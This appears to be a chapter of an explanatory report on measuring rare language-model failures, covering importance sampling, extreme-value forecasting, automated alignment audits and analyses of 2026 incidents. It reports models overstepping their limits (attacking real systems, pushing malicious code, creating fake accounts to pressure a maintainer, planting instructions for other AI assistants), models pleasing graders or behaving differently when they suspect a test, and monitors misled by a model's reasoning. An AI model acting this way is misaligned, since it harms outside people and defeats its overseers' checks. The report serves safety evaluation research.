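Suppose the company's model fails on one particular post with probability r = 1 in 10,000. A batch of 1,000 summaries of that post would contain no failures 90% of the time. The company would need about a million summaries to estimate r with a standard error of 10% of its value.

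Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the outputs from a *proposal*, a second model that fails more often. With k outputs from the proposal,

estimate of r = (sum of w(y) over the outputs y that are failures) ÷ k,

where w(y) is the probability of y under the company's model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every output that counts as a failure of the company's model. Its variance is

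(r × w̄ − r²) ÷ k,

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that the company's model produces. If the company's model serves as its own proposal, every weight is 1 and the variance is r(1 − r)/k, as in ordinary sampling. The ideal proposal would write only failures, in the same proportions as the company's model does. Every weight would then equal r, so the variance would be zero and a single output would give the exact answer. But nobody can usually sample from this ideal proposal, and computing its weights would require knowing r already.

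In the following example, each of the model's failures on the post is either an invented date or an invented name, and all failures of the same kind have the same weight.

| | Invented dates | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the company's model | 0.008% | 0.002% |
| Probability under the proposal | 20% | 0.5% |
| Weight | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Expected number in 1,000 proposal outputs | 200 | 5 |
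| Number × weight | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Dividing the total of 0.10 by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 980,000 summaries to match that precision. Invented names are a fifth of the model's failures, but they cause most of the variance because the proposal rarely produces them.

Savings in practice are much smaller. The weight of an answer is a product of ratios over all its tokens, so weights vary widely even among similar failures, and a few large ones can reduce the effective sample size. A proposal must therefore fail often while still writing much as the original model does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds such a proposal by altering the original model's internal activations and then blending the altered model with the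 original. It uses a small share of its queries to choose the strength of the change.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the whole approach has the drawback of causing many failures during testing. A harmful answer can stay in a log file, but an agent acting on real systems could do damage.

### What 10,000 answers to one question reveal

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer per query by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 answers per query. The table shows the share of queries for which the judge marked at least one answer as harmful.

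| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per query.

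With 10,000 answers per query, even a very low rate of false alarms from the judge could inflate the last column. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their method's limitations.

They then estimated r(x) for each query from 1,000 proposal outputs, and the results generally agreed with estimates from the 10,000 ordinary samples. Across their experiments, which also covered flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

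This agreement is weaker evidence for the rarest failures. When r(x) is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary samples contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failures, which introduces another selection bias. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 entered the comparison only if a failure turned up, and its estimated rate from ordinary sampling was then at least 1 in 10,000.

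Liu and colleagues re-ran the method on three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. In the first two cases, the proposal produced harmful answers less often than the original model did, so it couldn't have helped much. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method and may have used a worse proposal than Angell and colleagues did, but their results show how much the method's accuracy depends on the choice of proposal.

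Their own method, weighted ensemble, samples from the original model, so it needs no separate proposal distribution. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses it at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped. On the same three kinds of request, the method's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%.

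### The effect of small changes in wording

A precise estimate of r(x) applies only to the exact wording of the query. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, without trying to make harmful answers more likely, and found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

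Choosing the worst of 25 noisy estimates risks the winner's curse, but ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. In a subset of 100 queries, sampled 100 times each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

Measuring r(x) more precisely for a fixed list of questions therefore does little to show how often a model fails in use. A developer would need r(x) for a random sample of what users send. Angell and colleagues did not have such a sample, and they say that modeling ordinary users' prompts would be valuable future work. They also tested only single questions, and only models that don't reason before answering.

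### Estimating the share of inputs that cause a failure

Wu and Hilton had earlier studied rare inputs instead of rare outputs. They made each model deterministic by always taking its most likely next token, so r(x) was either 0 or 1. They estimated the share of inputs that led to a given token. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Python code fragments.

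Because the researchers defined the input distributions themselves, they knew the exact probability of every input. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find such tokens reliably.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make a model produce a particular rare token, with extrapolation, which needs no such input. The better extrapolation method split each of the model's internal states into two parts and treated the parts as independent. It could then combine the first part of one state with the second part of another, which turned 65,000 real states into over 4 billion artificial ones.

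The score for an estimate q of a true rate p was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. On the four-layer model, the two importance sampling methods averaged 1.48 and 1.92, the better extrapolation method 2.16, and a constant guess 2.62. Importance sampling also outperformed extrapolation on the smaller models. But even the best method was rough, since its average score was slightly worse than the 1.40 that an estimate ten times too high would receive.

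In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to how Wu and Hilton made this comparison. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer who needs an estimate won't know the true rates. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and applied it to unadjusted estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

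They also tested a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, for example by treating a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied with extrapolation on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, extrapolation did better because it erred on the high side. The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

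### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues start from r(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for a few hundred or a thousand queries. They assume these queries come from the same distribution as future use, and forecast the highest r(x) among many more queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability r(x) into a score, −ln(−ln r(x)), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern, which implies that at the top of the range, the log of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to smaller shares.

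If the line fits, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the log of the highest expected r(x) by a constant factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest r(x) is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. A line through just these two points gives a factor of 4/6, or two thirds, so successive tenfold increases move the exponent from −6 to −4, then −2.67, then −1.78.

| One query in | Has an r(x) of at least | Source |
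|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

From this line they forecast the highest r(x) among n queries, the share of queries with r(x) above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one, because the small risks add up.

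### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main tests, Jones and colleagues ran several versions of Anthropic's Claude models on model-written queries about 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 queries per substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

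| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest r(x) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method underestimated the highest r(x) in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the overall figure, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

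A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had an r(x) above 50% but a later query did. This figure doesn't count false alarms. The method also worked fairly well for non-adversarial use. In a test that varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

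Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their own estimates of r(x). If F is the share of queries with an r(x) at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has an r(x) above it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results for the other 70% well. But this test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every question had versions in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

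### When the forecasts break down

The forecast is based on ten queries, so luck in the test sample can change it a lot. If the highest r(x) in the example had been 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the line through the same two ranks would give 3% for the worst of 10,000 queries instead of 0.2%. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

The sample may also be too small to include rare inputs on which the model often fails. Suppose 1 post in 50,000 has a format on which the company's model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 posts has only a 2% chance of including one, and the r(x) values of the other posts would not reveal the problem. About two of every 100,000 posts in use would have the format.

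Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and they didn't test what happens when the two differ. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Because of this assumption, a developer can't use prompts from a red team's search as the test sample, except to forecast what a larger search of the same kind would find. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, whereas a popular model can receive billions a day.

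### Failures the proposal never produces

Reweighting cannot account for a kind of failure that the proposal never produces, because there are no samples of it to weight. If the proposal in the earlier example never invented names, the estimate would average 0.8 in 10,000 instead of 1. Its standard error would also fall by half, so the estimate would look more precise even though it was too low.

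The average weight can reveal a large gap in the data, but it isn't a useful warning here. The missing outputs have a probability of only 0.002%, so the weights average 0.99998 instead of 1. Blending the proposal with the original model gives every failure some chance of appearing, but a sample of ordinary size will still miss a failure whose chance is tiny.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect by changing the definition of failure after sampling. They tuned Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced very toxic text, and its average estimate was within 3% of the reference value. They reused the same samples with lower toxicity thresholds, so that milder text also counted as a failure. As the definition widened, the estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The versions of weighted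 ensemble that used the model's internal states stayed within 3%, because their samples came from the original model.

Drawing from the original model doesn't help if the failure depends on an input that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. But the outputs behave as if random, so anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability without finding an example. Researchers could do the same for a language model with a hidden trigger only if they understood its internal workings well enough to estimate how often the trigger would occur.

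## Behavioral audits that search for misconduct

A single answer is enough to reveal an invented fact, but misconduct such as deceiving a user or breaking into a computer can take hundreds of steps. Developers also rarely have a representative sample of the situations that would lead a model to misbehave. Auditors therefore use a second model to generate such situations. How often the tested model misbehaves in them depends on both models.

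### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models. The *auditor* creates the situation, the *target* is the model under test, and the judge scores the transcript. An audit has five steps:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation to try. For example, an accounting assistant discovers that its own mistake has cost the company money.
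2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario, with instructions for the target and simulated tools such as an email account.
3. The target acts, and the auditor makes up the result of each action, such as a manager's reply.
4. The auditor reads what the target did and decides what happens next. It can add pressure, or return to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception.

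The fourth step raises the measured failure rate, just as repeated attempts do in red teaming. If the target hides its mistake in 10% of conversations, an auditor that tries the decisive moment five times has a 41% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

Bloom, a later Anthropic tool, takes a description of one behavior and generates many scenarios to test for it. Its main measure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts in which the judge scores the presence of the behavior at 7 or more out of 10. Two models' rates are comparable if both are tested on the same scenarios. But because Bloom writes the scenarios to bring out the behavior, the rate is weak evidence of how often users will see it. In a September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic said that building alignment evaluations that represent how a model behaves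 in deployment is an open research problem.

Audits that find no misconduct should also report how many tasks the model attempted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to take part, so the result for those two covers only the tasks they accepted.

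### A lower bound for one prompt

Transluce, a research nonprofit, trains *investigator agents*, models that write prompts to bring out a behavior, described in words, in a target model. If the behavior is rare, most prompts never produce it in a small sample of responses, so the investigator gets almost no feedback on which prompts are better. Transluce addresses this with a *propensity bound*, a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, the target's responses to a prompt show the behavior.

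The idea is easiest to see when each output either shows the behavior or doesn't. Let p be the chance that the target shows the behavior on one prompt. A second model, the proposal, writes only outputs that show it, and w(y) is again the importance weight, the target's probability of an output divided by the proposal's. Then

ln p ≥ average of ln w(y) over the proposal's outputs.

The average of log w is never more than the log of the average of w, and the average of w can't exceed p, so the average of log w can't exceed log p. The two are equal when the proposal produces each kind of failure in the same proportions as the target does.

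In the earlier example, the company's model had a 0.008% chance of inventing a date in its summary of one post and a 0.002% chance of inventing a name, for a total of 0.01%. If a proposal invents a date half the time and a name the other half, the weights are 0.00016 and 0.00004, and averaging their logs and exponentiating gives a bound of 0.008%. A proposal that only invents dates gives the same bound. Missing a kind of failure makes the bound looser, but it still holds. An importance sampling estimate with the same gap would be too low, with no sign of the error.

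The bound applies to one prompt, which the investigator found by searching for a high bound. Transluce aims for prompts that an ordinary user could have written, but the bound doesn't measure how often users write them. If the investigator compares noisy estimates for thousands of prompts, the highest estimate also tends to be too high (the winner's curse), and a researcher would need fresh samples to confirm it.

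### Retesting the scenarios that failed

Developers often collect the scenarios in which a model misbehaved and run them again on the next version. Suppose an audit has 1,000 scenarios and the model has a 5% chance of failing each one, so about 50 scenarios produce a failure. If the developer reruns those 50 on the same model, about two or three will fail again, which is a drop of about 95% in the failure count with no change to the model.

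The size of this false improvement depends on how the chance of failure varies between scenarios. All three rows in the table have an average failure rate of 5%.

| Chance of failure across 1,000 scenarios | Failures in the first run | Failures when the same model repeats those scenarios | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 50 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 50% in 100 scenarios, zero in the rest | 50 | 25 | 50% |
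| 100% in 50 scenarios, zero in the rest | 50 | 50 | None |

The share of failed scenarios that fail again when rerun is the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is each scenario's chance of failure. A developer can't work this out from a single run of each scenario.

The remedy is to rerun the old model alongside the new one. Suppose the new version really halves the chance of failure in every scenario, from 5% to 2.5%. With one run of each of the 50 selected scenarios, the old model would fail about 2.5 times and the new one about 1.25 times, a difference too small to detect. With 20 runs of each scenario, the expected counts are 50 and 25, and the difference is nearly three times its standard error. Testing both models on new scenarios would also remove the selection bias.

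A single good outcome can mislead in the same way. In one incident that Anthropic assessed in September, an internal research model broke into other organizations' systems during a security exercise, then stopped when it realized the systems were real. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in that transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

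### The replay of the July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reran an older model in this way after an incident in July 2026. AISI had been testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve data. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

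In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. They summarized the transcript up to just before the model submitted the malicious code, using the same process as the original test. Mythos 5 had described real people as "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They had ten models continue from the summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the result of every action.

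They also added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary. These suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

Because Mythos 5 was one of the ten, the replay has the baseline that a simple retest lacks. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. If we treat the runs as independent, its true rate in that situation is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. A chance failure in the original run therefore can't explain the newer model's better result, though it could for the 50 scenarios above. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section that explicitly told the model not to.

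The replay is less informative about how a newer model would have behaved from the start. Each model inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had made and partly carried out, so the test measures how the model acts in a position it might never have reached. In the report's terms, the beginning of each transcript is off-policy for every model except Mythos 5. A newer model might continue an attack it would not have begun, or it might find the inherited plan strange and suspect a test.

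### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then looked for the same behavior more widely. An automated pipeline wrote 100 seeds, and Claude Opus 5 was the auditor in AISI's version of Petri. In each scenario, a model attempted a simulated security exercise with a stated target, starting from a summary of failed earlier attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went toward attacking a third party, from investigating it to trying to deliver malicious code.

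| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
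| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but apparently for different reasons (last column). Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that models held back by practical barriers could attack more often where attacking is easier. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

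The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low for another reason. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context window before the audit finished.

The true failure rate could also be above zero even when the observed rate is zero. If all 300 of Opus 5.5's runs were independent, its true rate in such scenarios could be as high as 1%. But the runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If each scenario always has the same outcome, there are only 100 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

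### Several rates for the same model

Anthropic ran its own tests as part of the September assessment of its separate incidents. In those incidents, Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises that should have had no internet access. One test recreated an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. The available figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 follow.

| Test | What counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
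|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original exercise | Any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organizations | 21% of runs | Not in this comparison |
| AISI's replay with 16 clarifications | Continuing the attack | 100% | Included, but varied by number of clarifications |
| AISI's 100 scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 1% |
| Anthropic's recreated exercise | A severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% |

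All the figures for Mythos 5 could be accurate, because each estimates a different quantity. The replay starts when the attack is already under way, so its 100% is a rate among runs that have reached that point. Multiplying that rate by the number of exercises Mythos 5 attempts would greatly overstate the number of attacks.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. From Mythos 5 to Opus 5, the rate fell by 98% in AISI's scenarios and by about 63% in Anthropic's exercise. Both tests support the conclusion that Opus 5 attacks less often in situations like these, but neither percentage measures how much safer it is in general. Anthropic's exercise has no allowed solution, which may be one reason its rates are higher, since a model that keeps trying has only disallowed options left.

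### Scenarios chosen because one model failed

Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck, but a comparison can still be unfair to the model whose failure inspired the test. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of scenario. Model A always fails in 50 of them, and model B always fails in a different set of 50, with 10 in common. Both fail 5% of the time overall. An auditor who builds a test from A's 50 failures will measure a failure rate of 100% for A and 20% for B. A test built from B's failures would reverse the ranking. Rerunning the models would not change either result, because each model always fails in the same scenarios.

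AISI chose to study supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, because Mythos 5 had attempted one. Mythos 5 is therefore at the top of the table partly because of what AISI chose to test. The wider audit reduces this problem by varying the details, but all 100 scenarios still concern the same general kind of misconduct.

Anthropic's tests provide some evidence that the difference is broader. One of them drew on an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The tests also included tasks that required a model to break out of its restricted environment. Across them, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models to attack outsiders or leave its environment. The Hugging Face scenario came from another developer's failure, so there is no built-in reason for it to make Mythos 5 look worst. But the tests all involve hacking, so they can't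 show how the models compare on other misconduct, such as deceiving a customer.

The same issue affects the analysis of the models' arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues asked each model whether the maintainer was real and counted the invalid arguments it gave that the maintainer was simulated, using a list of 15 kinds. One kind was citing a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 did this in 90% of its answers, and it made more invalid arguments overall than any other model tested. The researchers had compiled the list from arguments they saw in the models' answers, and Mythos 5 made 14 of the 15 kinds. Such a list could miss errors that only other models make, so it is better evidence that Mythos 5 argued badly than of how much worse it argued than the others.

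### When models suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that a situation is artificial, and Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two such suspicions with opposite effects. A model that thinks the systems are simulated may attack because it expects no real harm, which would make the measured rate too high. The rate would be too low if a model behaved well because it thought someone was testing its alignment.

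In the wider audit, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and also attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

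Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test. Then

measured rate = (1 − s) × f,

where s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test and f is its attack rate in the others. If Opus 5 suspected a test in 90% of runs, its measured rate of 1% would imply an f of 10%. For suspicion alone to explain the whole difference from Mythos 5's 60%, Opus 5 would need to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. That would require near-constant suspicion, but it isn't impossible, because models don't always write down what influences them.

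Under the same assumption, if Opus 5.5 suspected a test in 90% of its 300 runs, only 30 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Finding no attacks in 30 independent runs is compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 10%.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test introduces another selection effect. A model may become suspicious when it notices an opportunity to misbehave, so the remaining runs could be those in which it never noticed one. Filtering would then make the model look safer than it is. To avoid this, auditors would need scenarios that models rarely recognize as tests, or a way to change how suspicious a model is without changing anything else.

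GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Dismissing those actions would be a mistake, however. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 also said, wrongly, that its targets were simulated. Anthropic at first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that strong claim in its September assessment because the claim had relied on what the models said they believed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model has said that it is in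 a simulation.

### What models say and what they do

Asking a model whether an action would be acceptable could save an auditor a lot of effort, but the answers can be badly misleading about what the model will do. In the replay, once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it usually said so but still attacked every time. An audit based on its answers would have found a steady improvement that didn't appear in its actions.

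Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result partly depends on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic found a similar difference in its own incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. The researchers showed the model's tool results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript. The copies were much more likely to see the results as signs of a real system. The same model can therefore judge evidence poorly in the middle of a task even if it judges that evidence fairly well in isolation.

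Automated judges are often the same models that developers are testing. Researchers have described a *self-attribution bias*, in which a judge that looks reliable on another model's outputs is more lenient toward its own. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of runs, and one of them serves as the judge. If it detects 90% of the other model's misconduct but only 60% of its own, the measured rates will be 18% for the other model and 12% for the judge. Checking the judge against human labels on the other model's transcripts would not reveal this leniency.

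In AISI's wider audit, Opus 5 was the auditor, the transcript classifier and one of the models under test. If it classified its own transcripts leniently, its measured rate of 1% could be too low, but only extreme leniency could explain the gap between it and Mythos 5. Even if Opus 5 had missed four out of five of its own attacks, its true rate would be about 5%, far below the 60% for Mythos 5. Smaller differences, such as that between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are much less certain. A classifier from another developer, checked against human labels for every model, would make the comparisons more reliable.

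A judge can also make mistakes because the target's reasoning is persuasive. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or severe recklessness. The monitors caught Anthropic's other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Such errors are worse for an audit than random ones because they hide the cases in which a model has found a persuasive excuse.

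### Searching past transcripts

Developers can also search records of what their models have already done, which avoids inventing scenarios. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents. A later check of transcripts left out of that search found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

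Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts does not give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. Adding more transcripts like these would lower the rate without making the model any safer. The number of security exercises that had internet access by mistake would be a more relevant denominator.

Finding all four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew about these incidents when they designed the search, so it may be better at finding similar cases than different ones.

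### Models trained on similar tests

None of Anthropic's usual pre-release audits had warned of misconduct this serious. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such a test, which closes that gap, but the test will become less informative if developers train later models on very similar situations.

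Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases in each of ten equally common kinds of situation. Its developer tests one kind, trains on similar cases and eliminates the misconduct there. The rate measured by the test falls from 20% to zero, but the overall rate falls only to 18%. The test result would be the same if training had solved the problem everywhere.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared these possibilities by giving older Claude models different kinds of alignment training, then measuring misbehavior on a test built from fictional dilemmas and in separate audits. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the training cases were quite different from the test. Training on documents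 about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. A good score is better evidence when the training cases didn't resemble the test.

Training can also teach a model what its graders want in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader wanted.

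The design separates models that aim to please the judge from models that share the developer's aims. In most audits, the two usually behave the same way because the judge rewards what the developer wants. They behave differently only when the judge rewards something the developer doesn't want, or when the model thinks nobody is grading it. The experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency to please the judge is in models that have had safety training, but it gives auditors a reason to worry about scenarios that look like tests.

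Held-out tests offer some protection. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models but left some out of the training. The model also exploited the omitted biases, which suggested that it had learned a general strategy rather than a set of specific exploits. The same method can test for good behavior. In the September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training, and that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of its production models. Such a test becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use its results to choose the next training environments, just as a held-out dataset does.

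Outsiders usually can't tell how closely a developer's training resembled its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders find it hard to know whether training simply taught the models to game them. A developer could help by publishing how its training scenarios differ from those in its audits, and the results of audits that outsiders designed.

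### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers use audit results as part of a larger argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with an alignment assessment of the models, an analysis of how Anthropic trained them, and experience with earlier models. For misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find than Anthropic expects.

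Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The report covers the period to July 15, so it predates the discovery of the AISI incident on July 28.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker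 than the public evidence suggested.

This is a judgment about the evidence more than about the models. A reassuring audit, like a red team that finds nothing, is strong evidence of safety only if it would probably have caught a dangerous model. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't depend on the audit detecting bad intentions, but it weakens as models become more capable.

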